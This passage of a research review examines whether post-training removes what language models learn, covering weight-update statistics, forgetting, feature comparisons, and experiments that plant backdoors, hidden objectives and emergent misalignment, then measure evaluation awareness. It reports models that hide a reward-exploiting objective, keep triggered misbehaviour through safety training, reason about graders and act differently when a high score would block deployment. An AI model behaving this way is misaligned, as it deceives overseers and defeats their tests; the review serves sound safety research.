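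The changed weights were spread fairly evenly through the model, and the updates to each weight matrix had nearly full rank, so they were not confined to a few patterns. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs but updated only these weights, they got nearly the same models, which did as well or better on the tests. How many weights changed seemed to depend mainly on whether the training text resembled what the model would have written anyway. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with it and 68.8% without), which casts some doubt on Lee and colleagues' guess that the penalty explains why weights move so little.

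*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) traced the unchanged weights to rounding. Developers usually store weights in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so a training step that moves a weight by 0.000001 is lost to rounding. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a more precise format, the models performed identically but no longer had unchanged weights.

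Reinforcement learning therefore probably pushes on most weights, but very weakly. This fits the small steps described in the earlier section on removal, but the number of changed weights is little evidence of whether training removed or kept an abstraction. In an 8-billion-weight model with 81.4% of its weights unchanged, about 1.5 billion have changed, which is more than enough to delete an abstraction. A model could also lose the use of an abstraction when only a handful of weights change, as the wrappers of 5 to 15 units suggest.

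### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues mainly wanted to study forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming. They ran each method dozens of times with different settings so that they could compare models with equal success on the new task. At equal success, GRPO without a KL penalty left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning made them considerably worse, especially in the mathematics experiment.

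The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the starting model, measured by KL divergence. To study this with less computation, the researchers trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then continued training on only the digits. In this second stage, any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one. KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In the language models, KL divergence on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the small network's weights accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and the change in its internal activity accounted for just over half.

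The clothing test is a fair small-scale version of step 3, because training no longer rewarded recognising clothes once it had moved on to digits. The network did forget, but how much depended on the training method. It forgot slowly under reinforcement learning, faster under supervised training on arbitrarily chosen labels, and least under supervised training on the labels closest to its existing answers. A preference for simplicity does not explain these differences.

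What does explain them, according to Shenfeld and colleagues, is that reinforcement learning works with the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer half the time and three different right answers with probabilities 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. If reward is 1 for any right answer and 0 otherwise, there are endless ways to score perfectly, including always giving the third answer. Reinforcement learning keeps the right answers in their old proportions, at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because it strengthens whatever the model already produces. This is also the perfect solution with the smallest KL divergence from the start, ln 2 or about 0.69. Always giving the third answer would have a divergence of ln 20, about 3.0. The researchers prove that policy gradient training converges to the closest perfect solution in general, for right-or-wrong rewards and under idealised assumptions about which answer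 distributions a model can represent. (The proof uses the divergence of the new model from the old. The divergence in the other direction predicted forgetting slightly better.)

Closeness to the starting model is therefore an inductive bias, but it differs from simplicity because it depends on where training began and not only on the solution itself. If the model starts with a complex set of behaviors, the closest solution keeps most of them.

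A formula that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss makes the contrast plain. In Bayesian inference from *n* examples, the solution with the lowest value of

*n*ℓ + λ ln *n*

has the highest probability, where ℓ is its average loss and λ is its complexity (the local learning coefficient). Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10 and a complex one has λ = 50, but the loss of the simple one is higher by 0.01. The simple solution wins up to about 42,600 examples, even though it fits less well. Nothing in the formula refers to the model's earlier habits. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution might be the dangerous one, and they caution that SGD need not find what the formula favours.

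In reinforcement learning, the bias with the best direct evidence tends to preserve what pretraining has built. But it only affects which of several equally rewarded solutions training reaches, so it does not protect habits that reduce reward. It also concerns the model's answers, not its internals, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic account of why large shifts disrupt old abilities. Many models also go through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and that earlier stage may preserve less.

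### A compression argument for persistence

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use compression, which is closely related to simplicity, to argue that pretraining should outweigh later training. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, so they treat a language model as a compressor with limited capacity. It has to compress a huge collection of pretraining text, a much smaller collection from alignment training, and a still smaller one from later fine-tuning.

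A compressor that can't compress every collection well saves the most space by compressing the largest one well. Let *k* be the size of the pretraining collection divided by that of the alignment collection. Ji and colleagues prove that, as new data arrives, compression of the alignment text gets worse about *k* times as fast as compression of the pretraining text. With a million pretraining documents and a thousand alignment documents, *k* is 1,000. The proof assumes that the probabilities of different responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are common and most are rare.

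If this is right, a pressure towards short descriptions protects the abstractions that pretraining needed, and what the model learned in alignment training is lost first. That is nearly the opposite of the assumption in step 3. But the theorem describes a single model fitted to all three collections together. In real fine-tuning, the model is trained only on the newest data, and nothing rewards it for continuing to compress the old text. An ordinary network might equally forget its pretraining then, so the theorem alone can't explain why models don't.

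The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Ji and colleagues took aligned models of several types and sizes and fine-tuned them to reverse the alignment. Performance on the aligned behaviour fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once the models were near their pretrained behaviour. They call this tendency to return to pretrained behaviour elasticity. They report that it was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data, and that models returned faster when they had been aligned more thoroughly.

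This return to pretrained behaviour makes sense if alignment training mostly bypasses old abilities. It is weaker evidence about particular abstractions, because the experiments measure how well a model predicts two kinds of text. An abstraction that affected neither prediction could be lost without changing the result. Still, the trend with size is some evidence against expecting step 3 to become more reliable as models grow.

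### Features before and after post-training

More recent work tries to list the features a model has before and after post-training. A common tool is the crosscoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of features from the activity of two models at once. Each feature in the dictionary has a direction in the starting model, **d**_base, and one in the tuned model, **d**_tuned. The lengths of these directions show how much each model's activity reflects the feature. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives the usual measure,

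*R* = ‖**d**_base‖ / (‖**d**_base‖ + ‖**d**_tuned‖)

If the lengths are 2 and 2, *R* is 0.5 and the models share the feature. If they are 2 and 1, *R* is 0.67 and post-training has weakened the feature. If they are 2 and 0.1, *R* is 0.95 and researchers would class the feature as belonging only to the starting model.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) describes three clusters of features as the usual result of comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version: features found only in the base model, features found only in the tuned model, and features shared by both. The features found in only one model are active more often than the shared ones. Taken at face value, the three clusters mean that post-training removes some features and adds others.

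A crosscoder learns from the models' activity on a sample of text, so a feature can look absent because the tuned model no longer activates it on that sample. The toxic units in GPT-2 became less active while their weights stayed almost the same, and comparing activity alone could make such a change look like deletion. The crosscoder can also represent one shared feature as two features, each exclusive to one model. To discourage this, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reserves 6% of the dictionary for features that both models must share. It then sorts shared features by whether post-training preserved, strengthened or weakened them, or changed their direction. A change of direction is the closest to a change of role, because the feature remains but later layers will respond to it differently.

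Comparing two models at a time also makes it hard to match features across comparisons. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) points out that separate dictionaries may divide the same activity into different features, so a feature found by comparing the base model with a supervised one has no fixed counterpart among those found by comparing it with a reinforcement-learned one. The paper therefore uses one crosscoder for all three models. This matters for step 3 because a feature missing after reinforcement learning might already have been missing after supervised fine-tuning.

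*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) avoids the problem by tracking a fixed set of features. Features related to format generally became stronger, and those related to content became weaker. One group of suppressed features responded to garbled characters, stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, leaked code and long runs of blank lines. Such text probably lowers reward, so the ordinary gradient is enough to explain the suppression, without any pressure towards simplicity.

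In one training run in the same study, the model learned to give bare answers without any working. Its answers on the training prompts shrank from 205 tokens to 9, while its reward stayed high. On other prompts it still wrote normally, and the features associated with reasoning were still active. The model had stopped using its reasoning ability where it earned no reward, but training had not removed the ability, although the training prompts alone could suggest that it had.

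### Abilities that get worse

The strongest evidence against a pure bypass account is that some post-training makes models worse. In the comparison of alignment methods just mentioned, a Llama model's average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.33 to 2.12 after training with ORPO, a preference method that uses no reference model. It scored poorly in every category. Other preference methods improved the same model, including one that also uses no reference model, so the lack of one can't fully explain the drop.

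Losses can also be uneven. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies a version of DPO with an added term meant to retain old abilities. Performance fell most, by 30 points, on a task called router, but by only 3.52 points on a structured-output task. At least 96% of the learned preference came from making rejected answers less likely, and much of this pressure concerned style. The router task's format was the furthest from the style of the training data.

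Yet the log probability of the correct router answers had fallen only 1.4 times as much as that of the structured ones. A small change in probabilities can change behaviour abruptly. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.52 and a wrong one 0.48, and training reverses them, the model's preferred answer is now wrong every time, even though almost nothing inside it may have changed. A test score can therefore drop sharply while the ability it measures stays nearly intact.

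The same uncertainty applies to the forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues measured after supervised fine-tuning. They recorded lower scores, but did not test whether a little retraining would restore the abilities faster than it would teach them to a model that never had them. Reverse fine-tuning with such a comparison remains the best test of whether an ability has been lost or is just unused. Even then, fast recovery shows only that something useful survived, and slow recovery could mean that training disrupted the old mechanisms without removing them. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) includes a related check in its definition of success, which is how far an unwanted behaviour returns after further training. However, researchers had put the behaviours it tested into the model themselves.

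A probe can fail in a way that looks like deletion even though the information is still in the model. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) studies a trace that memorising a text leaves in a language model. The trace is separate from the mechanism that recites the text, and it remained after every attempt to erase the recitation, including five published unlearning methods. Training the model directly against a probe worked better, but it could reverse the signal instead of removing it. A probe that answers a yes-or-no question correctly 10% of the time is as informative as one that is correct 90% of the time, because flipping its answers gives the same accuracy.

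After correction for this, training against the probe lowered its accuracy at five targeted depths of the network from at least 98.8% to between 50% and 71.4%. At the best untargeted depth, a probe still read the trace with 88.1% accuracy. The training was designed to remove one known piece of information and used a direct measurement of it as the target, whereas ordinary feedback has no such target.

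## Experiments that plant a trait in a language model and try to train it away

When a probe finds no trace of an abstraction after training, the abstraction may never have been there. Some researchers avoid this problem by planting the trait themselves. They fine-tune a language model until it has, say, a hidden objective, then train it further and measure how much of the trait is left. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Planted traits often survive further training, but this depends heavily on how the researchers planted them and what they train the model to do next. In some of these experiments, simplicity bias seems to strengthen a broad abstraction.

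### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a particular cue, then tried to remove this behaviour with supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. The planted behaviour could persist through all three, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its cue better instead of removing the behaviour.

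Hubinger and colleagues also found that larger models were more resistant. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post named after the paper, tried to replicate this result. The behaviour was also more durable in models trained on answers written after a passage of reasoning, even though the researchers had deleted the reasoning from the training text.

Much of the persistence can be explained without supposing that the model behaves well in training to protect an undesirable goal, though some people took the result as evidence that a model could do this. Ordinary training prompts don't contain the cue, so whatever produces the planted behaviour is inactive on them and gets no gradient. Adversarial training is a harder test because it searches for prompts that provoke misbehaviour, but it can penalise only the misbehaviour it finds.

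### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an online report, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with two open models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Every model with the planted trait at first misbehaved on 100% of prompts with the cue. The team then fine-tuned the models on ordinary prompts without the cue, paired with either normal helpful answers or pirate-style answers.

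| Model | How the team planted the behaviour | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | Adam, answers written after reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion weights | Adam, answers written without reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion weights | SOAP (another optimizer), answers written after reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion weights | Adam, answers written after reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
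| 8 billion weights | Adam, answers written without reasoning | Still there | Still there |

The behaviour was more durable in models that had learned from answers written without reasoning, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues reported. The planted misbehaviour was the same with and without reasoning, which may explain part of the difference. The effect of size is unclear. The most durable behaviour was in a small model, and the team had used less text to plant it than in any other case, although more planting generally made the behaviour more durable. In other replications small models lost the behaviour easily, and the original comparison of sizes covered only reinforcement learning. The team also tested planted models made by others, and training on normal answers removed the behaviour from all of them with little loss of ability.

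The pirate answers are surprising because they are unrelated to the planted behaviour. The team suspects that talking like a pirate spread to prompts with the cue and replaced the earlier response. But when the team trained the models to talk normally again, the misbehaviour returned. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the misbehaviour without removing it, much as DPO did with toxic text in GPT-2.

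In most of the runs, the team froze the planted model's weights and trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights whose effect is added to that of the frozen ones. The weights that produced the planted behaviour therefore stayed in place, and training could only learn a correction to them. This can't fully explain why the misbehaviour returned, because it also returned after pirate training that changed all the weights.

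Pirate training suppressed the behaviour in the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10^−4, but took more than ten times as long at 10^−4. If only the total size of the steps mattered, three times as long would have been enough. Both rates are at least a hundred times the rate in the reinforcement learning recipe described earlier, although adapters usually need higher rates than full models. The training also made the models somewhat worse at other tasks, but the team thinks further training could mostly repair this.

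In several runs, the misbehaviour disappeared early in training on normal answers and came back as the training continued. The team could neither explain this nor predict when it would happen. A developer who stopped training while the misbehaviour was absent would have concluded that training had removed it.

### A hidden objective

Experiments that plant a reflex provide little evidence about what happens to a goal. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) came closer to planting a goal by training a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that predict human ratings during RLHF. They first trained it on invented documents describing about fifty errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate or answers that recommend a film. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors and to hide that it was doing so. They left five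 errors out of this second stage, so the model had read about them but was never rewarded for exploiting them.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated this with a Llama model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. DPO made the model more often exploit both the errors in its training examples and the five errors that the examples left out. The model had apparently learned something like "do what reward models like", and used what it had read to work out what that meant in new cases. Learning a separate habit for each rewarded error would have fitted the training examples equally well.

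A preference for short rules would produce this result, since one general rule replaces more than forty specific ones. When the researchers instead used supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring answers, the model generalised much less well to the errors they had held back.

They examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down one model's activity into a dictionary of features, much as a crosscoder does for two models. One feature became active when the model added a film recommendation, used unnecessary decimal places or encouraged people to vote, all habits that the documents describe. It was also active on the documents. This suggests that the habits share a mechanism, but the feature isn't specific to pleasing reward models. In the original Llama model, it responds mostly to technical text, including chemistry and machine learning.

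After a final round of training taught the model not to reveal its objective, its admissions in automated interrogations fell almost to zero, but it exploited the errors as often as before. More of the objective remained accessible in the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. That model revealed information about the errors in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it completed third-person descriptions of an assistant.

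The survival of the objective is not strong evidence that such objectives resist removal. The last round penalised only admissions, so it did not discourage exploiting the errors. Concealment also served the objective, because in the invented documents reward models mark down any answer that admits to flaws in the training process. Sheshadri and colleagues also froze the adapter from each stage before training the next.

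It took little training to strengthen the objective, which is more informative for step 3. The learning rate for DPO was 5 × 10^−7, half that of the reinforcement learning recipe. At this rate, weight decay and noise would barely affect an unused abstraction, but a steady gradient could still amplify a useful one.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) planted a general trait by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

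Later work found the effect in many other settings. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) produced it by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for incorrect answers. Turner and colleagues (2025) found it in models with as few as half a billion weights. One of their 14-billion-weight models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts on other subjects, respectively.

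A model trained on bad medical advice could learn at least two rules: give bad advice in general, or give it only about medicine. Both fit the training examples, which contain only medical questions. The general rule is shorter because it doesn't need the condition about medicine.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigated why models learn the general rule. To get a model that learned the narrow rule instead, they had to add a KL penalty that discouraged changes outside the training subject. They then compared the two solutions on efficiency (how low the loss gets for a given size of weight change) and stability (how well a solution withstands disturbance). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by both measures, the general solution was much easier to reach.

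A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the model can change its medical advice by strengthening a broad feature for bad advice by an amount *b*, or a narrow one for bad medical advice by an amount *n*. The log-odds of a bad medical answer then rise by

3*b* + *n*

The factor of 3 is an assumption, chosen to represent a model that already has the broad feature and uses it in many later computations. Gradient descent starts with both changes at zero and increases them in the ratio of their slopes, 3 to 1. When *b* = 3 and *n* = 1, the log-odds have risen by 10, with 9 of that from the broad feature, and the sum of the squared changes is also 10. If a penalty on other subjects holds *b* at zero, *n* has to reach 10 to raise the log-odds by the same amount, and its square is 100. The narrow solution therefore requires ten times the sum of squared changes, even though it affects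 fewer subjects.

Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None gave clearly better behaviour on other subjects at the same training loss. In most cases, the further the loss fell on the financial data, the worse the model behaved elsewhere. Their search covered only one model and one dataset, so another method might still find a narrow solution easily.

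These results support step 1, if simplicity means small weights or a rule that is short for a model that already has the relevant concepts. But they count against the conclusion people draw from step 1. In these experiments, the preference for a simple rule strengthens a broad, undesirable abstraction, because using it everywhere is simpler than learning when to use it.

### The feature behind the broad misbehaviour

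The abstraction also has to be in the model already. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. From its 2.1 million features, they selected those whose activity increased most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then tested which of them affected behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the toxic persona feature, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activity made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the activity of misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour.

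They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to represent many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the unpleasant ones because they make bad answers more likely. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time, and weakening them brought misaligned models back to nearly their original behaviour. The researchers also searched a million web documents and linked the features to stories about villains and domination.

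GPT-4o had already been trained not to give malicious answers before Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it. The features survived that earlier training, and fine-tuning on only 6,000 examples was enough to make them influential. This is evidence against a strong version of step 3, but it doesn't settle whether the model needed the features. The toxic persona feature also responds strongly to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Recognising such prompts may well help a model refuse them, in which case step 4 fails for this feature.

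The feature can also become more active before behaviour visibly changes. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad code or bad health advice, the feature's activity rose substantially while the measured rate of misaligned answers was still zero.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to explanations that rely on a single evil character. They used the model's activity before fine-tuning to measure how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model tended to misbehave more on closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompts that instruct a model to play an evil character did not produce this pattern.

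They also converted training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content, which reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. In one model, the internal directions for misalignment after medical and financial training were similar (cosine 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it behave worse.

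The general solution is therefore less general than its name suggests, and there may be several broad abstractions that fine-tuning can strengthen. Even so, what the models learned applied well beyond their training examples. The dependence on distance also fits the earlier account of overwriting.

### Reversing the change

Emergent misalignment is easy to reduce. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than the secure-code training did. Some related kinds of misbehaviour also stayed above their original level in a longer run.

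Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for misbehaviour that such tests might miss. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of good chat answers. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. In contexts that resembled the insecure-code data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a model without any of this training. That is about ten answers out of 2,400, if the figure covers all three training runs. Models trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time in the same contexts. Training on good answers had removed most of the misbehaviour even in these contexts.

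Mixing good examples into the original training data had a different result. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions but 22.3% of the time in contexts like the insecure-code data. The good examples penalised general misbehaviour, so the model learned a conditional rule, which is more complicated than a general one but fits the mixed data better. The preference for the general rule therefore matters mainly when the data don't distinguish between the two rules.

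Later training that isn't aimed at a planted trait can also affect some traits differently from others. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on misaligned data and then on labels chosen for their consistency. Some methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in about 75%. But all the methods increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) more often than they reduced it. A general pressure to remove traits nobody asked for should not have had opposite effects on different traits.

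### Reducing failures that nobody planted

Developers have more success when they can measure a specific failure and train against it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. The target models were small open models that already showed these failures, so the researchers didn't need to plant them. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

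The best methods reduced all ten failures on a test the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced nearly all the failures in longer conversations designed to provoke them. This is good evidence that training can weaken traits that nobody deliberately planted.

The reductions were often far from complete, however. The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

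(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The agents closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap in two single runs on sycophancy with the full system. Some of the methods for jailbreaks also edited the model's internal direction for refusal, so gradient descent did not produce every improvement.

All these tests measure behaviour, so a model that has become less sycophantic may still represent what its user believes. The methods also directly penalised the failures or rewarded better answers, so they show what the ordinary gradient can do but are not evidence that training removes abstractions by default. When the agents optimised for only one test of a failure, the improvement didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other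 tasks.

### Whether planted traits are typical

The main objection to using model organisms as evidence is that a planted trait may be more or less durable than one that arises by itself. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that the sleeper-agent results are closer to ordinary research on planted triggers than to evidence about a model that protects its goals.

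Some features of planted traits should make them unusually durable. In the Llama replication, the team used about 470,000 examples to plant the behaviour in each large model, and tied the behaviour to a cue that ordinary text doesn't contain. A goal that developed in normal training would probably influence behaviour in many situations, which would give later training more chances to change it.

Other features of planted traits should make them fragile. Pirate training suppressed the behaviour in the large models with at most roughly 2,500 examples, about half a percent of the number used to plant it. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning often makes only a small change on top of a model's existing abilities. A trait from pretraining, by contrast, may rely on the same mechanisms as many abilities the model needs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*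 (2025), which examined 33 model organisms, gives another reason to think that planted traits are unusual, since a trait that developed over long and varied training might not leave such clear traces.

One response is to make the organisms more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes testing whether an organism's internal activity and written reasoning look natural. It cites Szablewski and colleagues, who found that interpretability results depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the organism. Another response is to study traits that nobody planted directly. Betley and colleagues' model gave malicious answers about ruling the world without being trained to, and the failures that the automated researchers reduced were already present. Training aimed at these traits reduced both kinds, which weakens the claim that only artificial traits are easy to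 reduce, but neither kind involves a model that behaves well in order to keep its goal.

In that case, according to the discussion on Redwood's blog, regularization or noise might gradually change the goal into a simpler one that still leads the model to behave well. That would be a real effect of simplicity on a hidden goal, but it would replace the goal rather than remove it. The change would also be very slow at the learning rates and decay settings of published recipes.

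## Developers' reports on whether frontier models represent being tested

Models learn the concept "this is a test, and something is grading it" in pretraining, and no developer sets out to reward them for noticing that they are in a test. This makes the concept a useful natural case for step 3. If feedback removes abstractions that don't help a model get reward, this one should have faded from heavily trained models, unless it does help. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. It can appear in what a model writes, usually in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), or only in its internal activity.

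### A rise during reinforcement learning

The clearest figure comes from OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), which follows the company's reasoning model o3 through part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers tested earlier and later versions of the model on scenarios from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. The scenarios tempt a model to lie, cheat or underperform, and an automated grader reads its chain of thought. The share of samples in which o3 treated the scenario as a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no scenarios of this kind.

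On difficult engineering tests, that share stayed at zero. But a broader kind of reasoning, which the researchers call metagaming, became more common on both sets of tests. A model is metagaming when it reasons about grading or oversight outside the scenario, for example when it is given an impossible coding task and considers which hidden tests will run after it submits an answer.

In the scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. This doesn't fit the explanation that the model mentions tests more often because it writes more. The researchers also ran two versions of a scenario in which the model answers a quiz. In one, the model reads that a score above some threshold will block its deployment, and in the other, a score below the threshold will block it. Evaluation awareness rose significantly only when a high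 score would block deployment, which doesn't fit well with a general habit of talking about tests.

These checks do not show whether the model recognised tests just as well at the start and only later began to write about them, because the researchers measured text, not internal activity. During training, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" also increasingly referred to oversight outside the story, and finding them took extensive manual review. The researchers had no comparison run with different rewards, though OpenAI has seen metagaming increase in more recent runs too. A comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes an OpenAI observation that reasoning about the reward process also increased when models received more capabilities training after safety training.

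*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an online essay, also questions whether the transcripts show what OpenAI takes them to show. One of its examples is a question from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which asks models, among other things, whether their developers are overseeing them. A model can hardly answer such a question without mentioning oversight.

Later alignment training did not consistently remove metagaming. Between the end of the capabilities phase and the released model, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples in the impossible coding task. In the quiz it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log scenario, metagaming dropped from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned behaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether these drops occurred because the model learned to behave well for better reasons or because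 it learned not to write its metagaming down.

### One family of models at four stages

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, made the before-and-after comparison that step 3 calls for, using two Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. They took 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each stage of training, they used the average difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of prompt as a direction. They then tested how well that direction separated real users' messages from questions in an honesty benchmark.

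It already separated them in the base models, after pretraining alone. It did so considerably better after supervised fine-tuning, and its performance stayed about the same after DPO and a final stage of reasoning training. The directions at the last three stages were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998, but their cosine with the base model's direction was about 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. Almost all of the change in the representation after pretraining therefore happened during supervised fine-tuning.

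When Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's activity towards the "evaluator" side, its output mentioned being tested more often, and this effect grew with each stage of training. Later training may have connected the abstraction more strongly to the output without changing the abstraction itself.

Spontaneous remarks about testing are harder to interpret. In the larger model, the share of answers with any sign of evaluation awareness rose from 0.9% in the base model to 3.4%, 3.8% and finally 6.1%, but nearly all of these signs were weak or ambiguous. Explicit remarks, including those in which the model adapted its strategy, fell from 0.53% to 0.13%, or from about 16 answers in 3,000 to about 4. The probe's score for a prompt was also a poor predictor of whether the model would mention testing. The correlation was below 0.19 in all six models in the study, and in four of them it was no stronger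 than for a random direction.

Real messages also differ from benchmark questions in style, so the probe might be measuring formality. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines this problem in open models. Swapping the formats of tests and ordinary conversations largely removed the models' ability to tell the two apart, with an AUC of at most 0.622 (0.5 is chance). Even a neutral rewording of test questions disrupted the behaviour of 13 out of 36 models. A probe trained on the original wording still scored at least 0.98, so the internal distinction survived a rewording that disrupted the models' answers. Much of the apparent evaluation awareness in models' behaviour may therefore be sensitivity to format.

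### What the system cards measure

For the largest commercial models, the evidence comes mainly from the developers, who publish it in system cards, documents that accompany a release and describe how the developer tested the model. Heidari and colleagues cite reports of evaluation awareness from Anthropic, Google (in 2025) and OpenAI. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often talked about being tested.

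Anthropic's figures come from automated audits, in which one AI model puts another through a large number of invented situations. The company has counted different things at different times:

| Model | What Anthropic counted | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The model privately considers whether this is a test | About 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The model voices suspicion of a test to a nontrivial degree | About 6% |
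| Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Internal readings connect test awareness to a choice the model makes | 32%, 35%, 36% and 43% |

The first figure comes from *Overview*, a page of online notes on the April 2026 card, and the second from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5. The rows don't form a trend, because a model can represent that it is being tested without saying so, and can say so without acting on it.

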